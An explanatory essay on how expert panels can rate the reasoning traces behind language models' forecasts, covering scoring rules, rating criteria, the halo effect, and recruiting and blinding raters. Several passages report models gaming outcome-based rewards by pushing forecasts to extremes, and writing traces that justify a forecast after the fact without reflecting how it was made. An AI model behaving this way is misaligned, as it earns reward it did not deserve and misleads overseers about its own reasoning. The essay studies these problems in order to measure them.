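# Expert panel ratings of the reasoning behind language models' forecasts

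## Forecasting models, reasoning traces and what a rating can measure

Language models that forecast events usually write out some reasoning before they give a probability. One way to evaluate that reasoning is to have a panel of experts rate it. The experts (economists, for example, if the question is about interest rates) read the text without knowing which model wrote it and score it on criteria such as clarity, depth, accuracy, coherence and relevance, often from 1 to 5. The usual alternative is to ignore the text and compare the probability with the outcome once it is known.

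Panels can score either reasoning traces or rationales. A *reasoning trace* is the text that a model produces before it gives its forecast. A *rationale* is a short justification that a person or a model gives with a forecast.

### How a model forecasts

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, define event forecasting as predicting whether a specific event will happen, or how probable it is, from information available up to a certain date. One of their examples is a question from 12 December 2023 about whether SpaceX would successfully launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. It resolved as Yes on 14 March 2024. A model whose training data stop in November 2023 has to forecast the answer, but one with later data may remember it. If it does, its trace is not a record of a forecast, even if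 the reasoning is sensible.

Most systems search for information before they reason. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that holds tournaments for bots, entered 65 bots of its own in the spring 2026 round, all using the same prompt but different language models. Metaculus says these bots generally run an internet search, forecast five times and submit an aggregate of the five answers. For yes-or-no questions, the prompt contains the question, the exact conditions for resolving it and a summary of the news. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, a scenario that ends in No and a scenario that ends in Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

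Much of what a reader would notice in such a trace therefore comes from Metaculus's prompt rather than from the model, so a rater who rewards the trace for considering both sides is partly rating the prompt.

Stronger systems are more elaborate. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the typical one as a frontier model plus a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process with various prompts and tools. Developers also rarely rely on a single run. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe two teams' entries to ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. xAI had its model produce eight forecasts and averaged them. Cassi used several models, had another model analyse their reasoning to produce a final forecast, and on some questions let a model revise the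 result if it was far from the market price. The published probability may therefore not come from any single trace. A panel that reads one of xAI's eight runs, for example, rates the reasoning behind only one of the forecasts that were averaged.

### Accuracy in late 2026

The best of these systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's latest tournament, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. On yes-or-no questions, one point is roughly a 1% difference between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July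 2026) lists several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the ForecastBench comparison date from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it supplies superforecasters' forecasts to clients, but the objection is fair. The institute's own post lists the age of the human baseline as a caveat.

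At this level of accuracy, an economist on an expert panel who rates a model's reasoning about inflation can no longer assume that their own forecast would have been better. Accuracy also does little to distinguish the leading systems. In the spring tournament, none of the top ten bots scored well enough for Metaculus to tell it clearly apart from the rest. Their reasoning may still differ. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found significant differences in reasoning quality between models that standard accuracy could not distinguish, though it tested them on general reasoning benchmarks, not forecasts.

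### What a single outcome can show

Researchers commonly score yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The scores differ by 0.40, even though the forecaster did the same work in both cases. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues put the average gap between superforecasters and the best models in early 2026 at 0.017.

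Suppose that 70% was the right answer, in the sense that events of this kind happen seven times in ten, and that a rival who overstates the evidence forecasts 95%. Seven times in ten, the event happens and the rival gets the better score, 0.0025 against 0.09. Over many such questions, the sound forecaster has the better average, 0.21 against about 0.27, but it takes more than fifty independent questions for the difference to reach two standard errors. Against a rival who forecasts 75%, it takes more than 1,300. The spring tournament had 99 questions on which Metaculus could compare bots with professionals.

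Lee and colleagues call the right answer in such a case the "hidden probability", and they use the SpaceX question to show what it consists of. They imagine an early test in February, between the date of the question and the final result. Let π be the probability that the test goes well, β the probability of final success after a good test, and α the probability of final success after a bad one. Then:

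hidden probability = (1 − π)α + πβ

If, for example, π is 0.8, β is 0.8 and α is 0.3, the result is 0.06 + 0.64 = 0.70. One model might reach 70% by working through this calculation, another by misreading a news story, and a third by copying a betting market. All three would get the same Brier score, 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, because the score depends only on the forecast and the outcome. More questions would distinguish them only if the three methods started to give different forecasts. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) treats the outcome as an incomplete measure of reasoning quality, since a lucky guess can turn out correct and a well-supported forecast wrong.

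### Why people want to judge the reasoning

The most immediate reason to examine a model's reasoning is to diagnose its performance. The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions and found that it did about as well as the market. The system's rationales suggested why. Good Judgment quotes the one for the April 2026 meeting, according to which the system "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A developer could try to fix this possible cause, which the scores alone would not have revealed.

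*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) applies the same idea in bulk. The researchers collected traces from one model before and after they fine-tuned it, and had a second language model mark each trace 0 or 1 for specific habits, such as using a base rate (how often similar events happened in the past). The average marks show which habits became more common in the text. Concluding that the model's actual method also changed requires assuming that the traces describe that method accurately.

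People also have to decide whether to rely on a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts and rationales from three AI systems (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) alongside the forecasts of human forecasters. When the systems differ widely on an open question, readers have little except track records and rationales to help them choose between the forecasts. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision makers get little from the probability of one outcome on its own, and that they need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so.

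Some forecasts can never be scored, such as a forecast of what would happen if the Democrats won an election that they went on to lose. Causal questions are even harder to settle. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of whether voting for one party would itself harm the economy. A bad economy might both bring that party to power and continue afterwards, so even a correct conditional forecast would not answer the causal question. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying to get around this with the strategy game *Freeciv*, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Nobody can rerun an election this way, so for real policy questions the reasoning is a large part of what there is to evaluate.

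Training is the third use of ratings and the most demanding. Developers can improve a forecasting model by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many forecasts and the training process strengthens whatever led to high rewards. Outcomes are an awkward source of reward because they arrive late and, as the 70% example shows, each one is noisy. Lee and colleagues describe another problem, which they consider peculiar to forecasting. A model can get a higher reward on its training questions by moving its forecasts towards 0% or 100% in the right direction, whether or not its evidence supports such confidence. In mathematics or programming, by contrast, they argue that a model can hardly reach the right answer without sound steps in between. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewards tied to one realised outcome may similarly encourage rationales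 that explain the known result instead of beliefs that the evidence supported at the time.

Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to reward the reasoning as well. They describe an earlier, crude attempt in which a model's developers penalised it for lapsing into Chinese while reasoning about questions in English. They suggest having experts compare pairs of traces, then using those comparisons to train a reward model, a program that predicts which trace people would prefer. They proposed this method but did not test it. It would also make bad ratings more harmful, since a model that trains on expert preferences will pick up whatever the experts reward, including things they never meant to reward.

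### Four questions behind one score

Suppose a panel gives a trace 4.5 out of 5. Readers of that result may take it as an answer to any of these questions:

1. Is the text well written?
2. Are its claims and inferences right?
3. Do traces with high scores go with accurate forecasts?
4. Does the trace show what produced the forecast?

In the SpaceX example, a trace might set out the February test, estimate the chance of success after a good test and after a bad one, and arrive at 70%. Any careful reader can tell whether that explanation is clear. Judging whether it is right calls for experts, because the rater has to know, or look up, whether such a test is scheduled and whether 80% is a defensible figure for it.

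Even an expert can't tell from one trace whether high scores go with accurate forecasts. Researchers have to score many traces and compare the scores with the outcomes once those are known. A trace also doesn't show what produced the forecast, since the model that copied its 70% from a betting market could have written the same paragraphs about the February test. To find that out, researchers have to experiment on the model, for instance by altering the trace and checking whether the forecast changes.

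Published measures differ in how well they separate these matters. *WorldReasoner* (2026) reports the Brier score separately from its measures of reasoning and evidence, which include recall of key events and precision of sources. *Filtered Reasoning Score* combines faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality into a single reasoning score. A single score makes it easier to rank models, but when it falls, readers cannot tell whether the facts or the writing got worse.

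A panel's scores are *reliable* if a second group of similar experts would give the same traces much the same scores. The usual evidence for reliability is inter-rater agreement, which is how much more the raters agree than they would by chance. Scores are *valid* if they measure what people say they measure. If every member of a panel unwittingly rewarded length, their scores would agree almost perfectly but would measure length instead of the quality of the reasoning. Validity also depends on how the scores are used, since the same scores may be a valid measure of clear writing but a poor guide to which forecasts will come true.

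*Plausibility* is how convincing a trace is to a reader, and *faithfulness* is how far the trace reflects what actually produced the forecast. *TimeOmni-o1* (2026), which presents a model that reasons about time series, shows that a good test of plausibility can fail to establish faithfulness. The researchers had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well each trace supported the forecasting model's output. They then paired the same traces with outputs from other, randomly chosen samples. The true pairs scored well above the random ones, so the traces were not generic text that would fit any data. The researchers note that a high score is still compatible with a model that settles on its output first and writes a justification afterwards, and they tested for that separately. A panel of human experts that sees only the trace and the forecast can't rule out that possibility either.

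## What clarity, depth, accuracy, coherence and relevance mean for a forecast

The names of the five criteria mean little until a panel writes down what each score stands for. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft et al., 2020) reviewed 165 papers in which people had judged computer-generated text. It counted more than 200 names for the qualities judged, and found that researchers used the same name for different qualities.

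Panels can reduce the confusion by attaching a description, or anchor, to points on the scale. For forecasts, the anchors for 1, 3 and 5 might read like this, with 2 and 4 for traces that fall in between:

| Criterion | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A specialist cannot tell what the model predicts or why | The forecast and main reasons are there, but the reader has to fill in steps or guess at terms | A specialist can restate the forecast and its reasons after one reading |
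| Depth | Repeats the question or recent headlines | Gives a base rate or a mechanism, but not both | Gives both, and weighs what sets this case apart from earlier ones |
| Accuracy | A claim that the forecast depends on is false or invented | The main claims are right, but lesser ones are wrong or out of date | Every claim that a rater can check was right on the day of the forecast |
| Coherence | Steps contradict each other | No contradictions, but important links are missing | Each step follows from the evidence or from earlier steps |
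| Relevance | Addresses a different event, date or condition | On topic, but much of the material would not change the forecast | Everything in the trace bears on the question as worded |

### The criteria one by one

*Clarity* is how easily a reader who knows the subject can tell what the model predicts and why. Raters who score it will notice undefined abbreviations, or a long list of facts with no sign of which ones mattered, but they won't learn whether what the model wrote is true. *NEXUS* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that forecasts series such as hourly temperatures and share prices from past values and news, and warns that "a fluent rationale can make an incorrect forecast appear credible". Clarity is still worth scoring because nobody can check a step they can't follow, though a low score may only mean that the text needs editing.

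*Depth* is how far the trace explains what makes the outcome likely. In forecasting this usually takes both a base rate and a mechanism that would bring the event about. A base rate alone ignores whatever is new in the situation, while a mechanism explains how something could happen but not how often it does. Raters who look for both will mark down a trace that only lists headlines, but they can still give a high score to one that describes a mechanism that doesn't exist.

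Depth is also easy to confuse with length. *TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reasoning about time series, judges models against model-written reference traces. Most of these traces are about 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments) long for solar power, electricity and traffic, but 1,600 to 1,800 for Apple and Amazon shares. The researchers suggest that prices need deeper causal analysis. But much of the extra length may be repetition, because the share data consist of five series, including the opening price, closing price and volume, and the sample trace goes through the same four headings for one series after another.

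Layout can have a similar effect. Das and colleagues used two language models as judges to compare their system's rationales with those of a plain language model. Their system did best on analytical depth, winning 85% of comparisons with one judge and 80% with the other, counting ties as half a win. But another model had merged the system's rationales and reorganised them under headings such as "Outlook" and "Key risk", while the competing rationales came straight from the benchmark's standard prompt. Some of the apparent depth may have come from this editing.

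*Accuracy* is whether the claims in the trace were right on the day of the forecast. It is easy to confuse with whether the forecast turned out right, which the Brier score already measures. The difference matters for one of the reference traces in *TFRBench*, which predicts a sharp drop in solar power on 7 and 8 April 2006 because of a tornado outbreak. *TFRBench* deliberately gave the model that wrote the trace knowledge of later events. A forecaster with data only up to March could not have named those two days, however good the reasoning.

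Ahamed and colleagues argue that without knowledge of future events, their reference traces would attribute real shocks to noise. To check whether this knowledge gave the references an unfair advantage, they told the models under test about the future events in 100 cases. The average reasoning score rose only from 3.08 to 3.11. Hindsight therefore probably explains little of the average gap, though it could still matter a great deal for a single trace like the solar one. To assess whether reasoning was sound at the time, a panel should judge its claims against what was known then.

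Checking the accuracy of a reasoning trace takes more than confirming that its citations exist. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. For a question about the price of bitcoin on 4 July 2025, the search model collected sources that included a page describing bitcoin as testing a ceiling of $70,000 and another that put the price two days before the deadline at $107,024. A trace that quoted the first page faithfully would have a real source but the wrong price. Even if every claim in a trace is correct, the conclusion may not follow from them.

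*Coherence* is whether the steps of the reasoning fit together. Raters who score it can catch contradictions and gaps, but a coherent argument can still start from a false number. A program can catch some kinds of incoherence, so experts' time is better spent on the argument in the text. For example, a program can check that the probability of bitcoin ending the year above $220,000 is no higher than the probability of it ending above $200,000. Yang and colleagues ran such checks on 21 models and versions of models, and all of them got the order right at least 90% of the time.

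*Relevance* is whether the material bears on the question as worded, including the date and the conditions for resolving it. The solar trace is good in this respect because it mentions several public holidays only to rule them out, since they don't affect sunlight. Rating relevance exposes padding and base rates that come from the wrong kind of event, but not omissions, because a trace can stick to the point throughout and still leave out the fact that should have decided the forecast.

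### An invented example

Suppose two models are asked whether the central bank of Marland, an invented country, will cut its interest rate on 18 March. Inflation there has fallen for two quarters in a row. The bank has cut its rate at 6 of the 24 meetings it has held in that situation, so the base rate is 25%. The models write these traces, which are also invented.

Trace A:

> Inflation has fallen for two consecutive quarters. Because the bank has left its rate unchanged, the real cost of borrowing has risen, and mortgage lending has slowed. A cut would relieve that pressure. The bank has cut its rate at about 70% of meetings that followed two quarterly falls in inflation. The governor's recent call for patience could delay a cut, but the slowdown in lending makes a long wait unlikely. I forecast a 72% chance of a cut.

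Trace B:

> Inflation down two quarters. Cuts at 6 of 24 such meetings, 25%. Governor on 2 March: no hurry. Shade down. 20%.

A careful expert who looks up the bank's record might score them like this:

| Criterion | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5 | 3 |
| Depth | 5 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 5 |
| Coherence | 5 | 4 |
| Relevance | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Trace A gets full marks for depth because it gives a mechanism and a base rate and weighs the governor's remark against them. The base rate is made up, but that counts under accuracy, not depth. Trace B gives no mechanism and doesn't explain why the governor's remark matters. Each score is defensible, but Trace A has the higher average even though it relies on an invented number.

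The error is serious. If 20% is the right probability, forecasts like Trace A's would have an average Brier score of 0.43 over many such questions, compared with 0.16 for forecasts like Trace B's. Answering 50% every time would score better than Trace A.

An expert who doesn't look up the record may do worse. If they can't tell which base rate is right and give both traces a 3 for accuracy, Trace A averages 4.6 and Trace B 3.6. Suppose instead that the bank does cut its rate, which on these figures happens one time in five, and that the rater takes accuracy to mean whether the forecast came true. Trace A then gets a 5 for accuracy and Trace B a 1, so the averages become 5.0 and 3.2 even though the reasoning in both traces is the same as before.

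### How other schemes divide the same ground

Researchers who rate forecasting models' reasoning rarely use exactly these five criteria. Prophet Arena, *TFRBench* and the evaluation in *NEXUS* each have their own set. Tan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *SEER*, have another, which they use to judge a system that learns from its past errors which news to look for. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FinSphere, a Real-Time Stock Analysis Agent*, had human experts mark reports on individual shares out of 100, with 20 points for the conclusion, 45 for content, 15 for expression and 20 for data. The closest equivalents are:

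| | Yang and colleagues | Ahamed and colleagues | Das and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | none | none | none | none | Expression, conclusion |
| Depth | Evidence extracted | Domain relevance | Analytical depth | Analytical depth | Content |
| Accuracy | Sources used | Forecasting correctness, event relevance | Event relevance and plausibility | Event relevance and plausibility | Data |
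| Coherence | Combination and weighting | none | Internal coherence | none | Content |
| Relevance | Evidence extracted | Event relevance | Event relevance and plausibility | Event relevance and plausibility | Conclusion |
| Number follows from reasoning | Mapping to final probabilities | Logic-to-number consistency | none | Logic-to-number consistency | none |
| Uncertainty | Uncertainties and counterpoints | none | none | none | none |

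Only Han and colleagues, whose company serves retail investors, give points for the writing itself. The three middle columns are similar, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because five researchers worked on all three papers and *SEER* adapted its method from *TFRBench*.

The problem that Howcroft and colleagues described persists. Despite its name, "domain relevance" is defined by Das and colleagues as the correct use of a field's terminology, and the top score in *TFRBench* requires "precise jargon". A trace can score well on this even when the forecast is poor. When Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast Apple's share price with the help of news, it averaged 4.99 out of 5 for domain relevance but 2.56 for forecasting correctness, which covers the trend, the seasonal pattern and the turning points. Ahamed and colleagues call one version of this problem "narrative bias", in which models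 forecasting share prices invented causal stories that made their forecasts worse.

The schemes also differ in how much guidance they give. Das and colleagues only ask the judge whether the overall reasoning is coherent. *TFRBench* has a short description for every score. On event relevance, a 1 means the trace mentions false events, a 3 means it identifies a real event but explains its effect vaguely, and a 5 means it gives a detailed and accurate causal explanation. Prophet Arena's descriptions are longer and stricter. For a 5 on sources, every fact needs a direct, authoritative source, the trace has to rank official data above news and news above blogs, and the link between the sources and the argument has to be very clear. These requirements share one score, so a trace with excellent sources but a vague argument fits the description of a 5 in one respect and a 3 in another, and raters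 may resolve the conflict differently.

Schemes also differ in what the judge sees. In *TFRBench* the judge has the actual future values. Tan and colleagues withhold the numerical outcomes, to stop the judge from favouring whichever forecast happened to come true, but they supply the events that took place. A judge who knows that there was a shortage of memory chips can guess whether the price of memory rose or fell. These differences make it risky to compare scores across schemes, even where the criteria have the same name.

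Jinu Lee and Julia Hockenmaier, in their 2025 survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the criteria for reasoning in general into four groups. Factuality is whether a step agrees with the question and with outside knowledge. Validity is whether the step is a correct inference. Coherence is whether earlier steps have supplied what the step needs, and utility is whether the step helps to reach the right answer. The distinction between validity and coherence would be useful to a panel, since "the bank is under pressure, so it will cut" is a bad inference even when an earlier step has established that the bank is under pressure. Utility is harder to apply to forecasts because raters can't compare a step with a known solution on the day of the forecast, as they can in mathematics.

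### What the five criteria leave out

The biggest gap in the five criteria is that none requires a rationale to show how the number follows from the reasoning. Yang and colleagues gave two models the same ten sources and the same market prices for a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal. The prices implied that Madrid had about a 74% chance of winning. GPT-4o lowered this to 70% and raised the chance of a draw, citing Madrid's injuries and new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash cited the same problems but gave more weight to the absence of Al Hilal's top scorer, and raised Madrid's chance to 79%. Both rationales are clear, relevant and coherent, but neither explains why its considerations justify a change of four or five percentage points rather than one or ten.

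Models differ a lot in how well their reasoning maps to their numbers. Across 11 models and settings on Prophet Arena, average scores for mapping the reasoning to probabilities ranged from 2.14 to 3.97, while those for extracting evidence ranged from 2.88 to 3.74. On the solar data in *TFRBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on domain relevance (4.92 to 4.70) but lower on logic-to-number consistency (3.36 to 4.88), so a panel that didn't rate consistency would have missed the larger difference.

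The two schemes define it differently, though. In *TFRBench* the numbers have to match the movement described in the text, so a trace that predicts a steep rise and then lists nearly flat values gets a low score. Prophet Arena is stricter and gives a 5 only if a reader should be able to derive every probability mathematically from the evidence and its weights. That standard suits a question with a good base rate and one or two adjustments, but on a question such as whether a government will fall, it may reward made-up precision.

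Models can produce such arithmetic on request. Yang and colleagues used a special prompt to get fuller, more structured reasoning for their judge to score, and each model's average Brier score changed by less than 0.02. They concluded that the prompt mainly produced a structured summary and did not improve the forecasting. So a trace that scores high for mapping may still not be faithful.

The other gap is uncertainty. A forecast of 20% expresses doubt about the event, but a reader also wants to know how firm the 20% is and what would change it. On Prophet Arena, a trace with no meaningful recognition of uncertainty gets a 1, a generic acknowledgement gets a 3, and a 5 requires several specific uncertainties and their effect on the probabilities. One prompt in *NEXUS* has the forecasting model state what would have to happen for its forecast to be wrong, but, oddly, the judge has no criterion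 for how well the model does this.

Trace B would still have scored lower if both criteria had been added to the average. Trace A's 72% follows closely from the invented 70%, so it deserves a 5 for that, and perhaps a 3 for uncertainty because it mentions that the governor might wait. Trace B might get a 4 and a 2. The averages over seven criteria are then 4.1 for Trace A and 3.7 for Trace B, which doubles the worse trace's lead. Each added criterion that a well-written trace can meet without being true makes accuracy a smaller part of the total.

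### Weights and averages

Yang and colleagues take the plain average of their five scores, which can hide differences that matter to a user. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 at its medium setting both average 3.73, but GPT-5 scores higher for combining evidence (3.69 against 3.39) and Gemini for turning it into probabilities (3.92 against 3.66). Llama 4 Maverick ranks just above GPT-4o (2.83 against 2.79) despite a much lower score for mapping (2.14 against 2.59).

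Weights are the obvious remedy. If accuracy has weight w in the Marland example and the other criteria have weight 1, the averages are:

Trace A = (20 + w) / (4 + w)

Trace B = (15 + 5w) / (4 + w)

Trace B scores higher than Trace A once w, the weight on accuracy, is above 1.25. With double weight on accuracy, Trace B scores 4.2 and Trace A scores 3.7. The threshold depends on the expert's scores. If the expert had given Trace B a 2 for both clarity and depth, w would have had to be above 1.75.

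A criterion's weight can also differ from its influence in practice. In Han and colleagues' scheme, expression is worth only 15 points out of 100. Their own system, FinSphere, came first with 70.88 points, 3.33 more than the runner-up, FinMem, which had 67.55. Expression accounted for 2.02 points of that lead, or about 60%, and content for 1.21. The conclusion and the data, worth 40 points between them, contributed only 0.10 because the two systems scored nearly the same on those criteria.

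The ranking may still be right, since readers of share reports benefit from good writing and FinSphere was also ahead on content. But a panel that publishes a total should also publish the separate scores.

For some flaws, a rule works better than a weight. A panel could decide that a trace with a 1 for accuracy can't get more than a 2 overall, whatever its other scores. Trace A would then lose clearly. The rule reflects how the criteria depend on each other, since a clear and coherent argument has little value if it rests on an invented base rate. But the rule also makes the result depend heavily on one judgement, so it only makes sense if raters have the time and sources to check the facts.

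### The halo effect

Raters may not keep the criteria apart, although all of this assumes that they can. In the halo effect, a rater's overall impression affects every separate score. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after he noticed that army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities were more closely correlated than seemed plausible. An expert who enjoys reading Trace A may give it a 4 for accuracy without checking any facts, and one who is irritated by Trace B's terse style may also find it shallow and disjointed.

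The usual symptom is a high correlation between criteria. Suppose that clarity and accuracy are really unrelated, and that each varies across traces with a variance of 1. If a rater adds the same overall impression, with variance h, to both scores, then:

correlation = h / (1 + h)

If an impression varies as much as the qualities themselves (h = 1), scores that should be uncorrelated will have a correlation of 0.5. Random error in the scores would lower this somewhat.

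High correlations don't prove a halo effect, because good traces may be good in several ways. In Han and colleagues' results, every pair of the four criteria has a correlation above 0.9 across the nine systems' average scores. The experts may have let one impression decide all four scores, but it is at least as likely that the weakest systems, such as FinGPT with 40 points out of 100, wrote worse, reasoned worse and used less data. Averages over 100 responses can't distinguish these explanations. That requires correlations across individual traces, preferably from the same model.

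When several experts rate each trace, a panel can correlate one expert's clarity scores with the same expert's accuracy scores, and then with a different expert's accuracy scores. If clear traces are more accurate, both correlations should be high. If the first is 0.7 and the second 0.2, much of the link between clarity and accuracy scores probably comes from each expert's personal impression or mood, not from the traces. But the second correlation will also be high if fluent prose makes all the experts more trusting. To detect a shared impression like this, the panel needs a measure outside the ratings, such as a count of false claims by a fact-checker who scores nothing else.

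An experiment gives the most direct evidence of whether experts score clarity separately from accuracy. Researchers can change one thing in a trace, for example by replacing a correct base rate with a false one of similar length, and have different experts rate the two versions. If the experts score the two qualities separately, accuracy should fall and clarity should stay the same. Ahamed and colleagues ran a similar test with an automated judge. When they inserted fabricated events into reference traces, or moved the traces to the wrong subject area, the average score fell from 4.22 to 1.34. But the judge gave each trace only one overall score, so we can't tell whether it would have marked down the writing along with the facts.

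## Recruiting experts and blinding them

An expert panel needs people who know the subject and people who can forecast, and they are often not the same people. Someone who follows central banks may notice that the 70% base rate in Trace A is invented, but deciding whether a cautious remark from the governor should move a forecast by five percentage points or fifteen takes forecasting skill. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, summarizes earlier research on human forecasters. That research found that subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters even in their own area, and that people who forecast very well in one domain don't necessarily do so in another.

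### Knowing a field and predicting it

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, recruited 25 specialists in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text), five for each of five topics in the field. The specialists read descriptions of pairs of ideas, such as two methods of getting a model past its safety training, and predicted which idea in each pair would do better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answers came from published experiments.

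The majority vote of the five researchers was right on 48.9% of the 45 pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and combined with a search tool for papers got 64.4%. Taking only the best researcher on each topic raises the human score to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose those researchers by their results on these same pairs, so some of the increase is luck.

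Of these experts, 68% had published on the topic they judged. But the sample was only 45 pairs, so a score of 48.9% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 34% and 64%. The pairs were also hard, as the fine-tuned system got 77% on the full test set. The experts' rate of agreement looks close to guesswork too. On average, an expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins.

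Specialists can still be good raters, because noticing a false claim is easier than predicting a result. An economist who can't forecast interest rates may know that Marland's bank cut its rate at 6 of 24 such meetings. But a panel shouldn't treat the economist's feeling that 72% is too high as a correction. One solution is to have specialists score accuracy and depth, and to have people with good forecasting records score how well the number follows from the reasoning. Those records need to cover more than fifty questions, so a short quiz during recruitment isn't enough.

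### Screening, pay and practice

Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, had 17 practitioners review answers from 11 language models about life cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. They asked for at least five years' professional experience and recruited through a United Nations working group on AI, its members' contacts and social media. This is a practical way to find specialists, but people who join a working group on AI may have stronger views about AI than their colleagues.

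Years of experience are a crude test of expertise, because an economist who has spent twenty years on labour markets may know little about central banks. It makes more sense to screen people on the topics of the questions. Wen and colleagues matched researchers to topics and also asked whether they had already read about the ideas in each pair. They dropped three of the 225 predictions because the researcher had read about both ideas.

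Experts can have conflicts of interest even if they don't work for a company that built one of the models. An economist may own bonds whose price depends on the interest-rate decision, or may have predicted the decision in a newspaper column. Candidates should declare these conflicts before they see any traces, so that the organisers can give the columnist other questions. An employee of one of the developers probably shouldn't take part at all, because blinding can fail.

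Hourly pay is safer than a flat fee for work that involves looking things up, because a flat fee rewards people for rushing. Wen and colleagues paid each researcher $50 per topic, and a topic had nine pairs on average. At the mean pace of 9.1 minutes per pair, that comes to about $37 an hour. For nine pairs, the fastest researcher, at 4.5 minutes per pair, would have earned about $74 an hour, and the slowest, at 15 minutes, about $22.

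Wen and colleagues separately paid 16 students to check the data for errors. A student earned $5 per item, but if a later checker found a mistake in it, $3 of that went to the checker. Over four rounds of checking, the error rate fell from 11% to 2.5%. A panel could use this scheme for claims with a right answer, such as a base rate. It would work badly for scores on depth, because raters would start guessing what their colleagues would say.

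Practice helps both the raters and the organisers. The students worked through 50 warm-up items. Donaldson and colleagues ran a trial on separate test items, held a feedback session with the participants, revised the questions and discarded the trial scores. The organisers of a forecasting panel could plant a few invented base rates in the practice traces to see which raters check facts.

Tired raters probably check less and miss more false numbers. Donaldson and colleagues chose questions with short answers partly because they thought long texts would be laborious to review and discourage people. A panel that rates reasoning traces can't avoid long texts, but it can keep sessions short and vary the order so that the same traces don't always come last.

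### Hiding the model

Raters who know that a trace comes from a model they admire may read it more generously. Even if the model's name is deleted, raters may still recognize the model from the trace's headings, its citation style or the names of its search tools.

In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had three experts score anonymised research ideas from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their own system. In the example they print, their system's idea comes with lists of medical and engineering evidence, and the other two ideas have none. If the experts saw the ideas in that form, they could have told which ones came from the system.

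Organisers can reduce these clues by giving every trace the same font, heading style and citation format. They should be wary of having another model rewrite the traces, since such editing may have made the rationales in *NEXUS* look better than they were. They also have to leave the sources in, even if raters could guess the search tool from them, because raters need them to check facts.

When a panel compares models with people, the experts must not know whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Wu and colleagues hid this from ten experts reviewing finished papers by mixing their system's manuscripts with human-written conference papers. Donaldson and colleagues told their reviewers that all the answers came from AI. Disclosing this is harmless if the aim is only to compare models with each other.

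The organisers can test whether the blinding worked by naming the three models once the scores are final and asking each expert to guess which model wrote each of 30 traces. An expert guessing at random would get about 10 right on average, and 16 or more only about 2% of the time. A high score doesn't prove that the format revealed the models, because an expert who believes that one model is the best may attribute the best traces to it and be right.

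In a double-blind panel, neither the raters nor the staff who deal with them know which model is which, so the staff can't give hints when they answer the raters' questions.

### Hiding the outcome

People judge a decision differently once they know its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. In one case, a physician decides on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched cases, the average gap was 0.70.

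Another of their experiments, about simple gambles, is a closer parallel to forecasting because the raters knew the exact odds. A man has to choose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Raters scored his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. Taking the gamble averaged 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome affected the ratings even when he turned it down. Choosing the safe $200 averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

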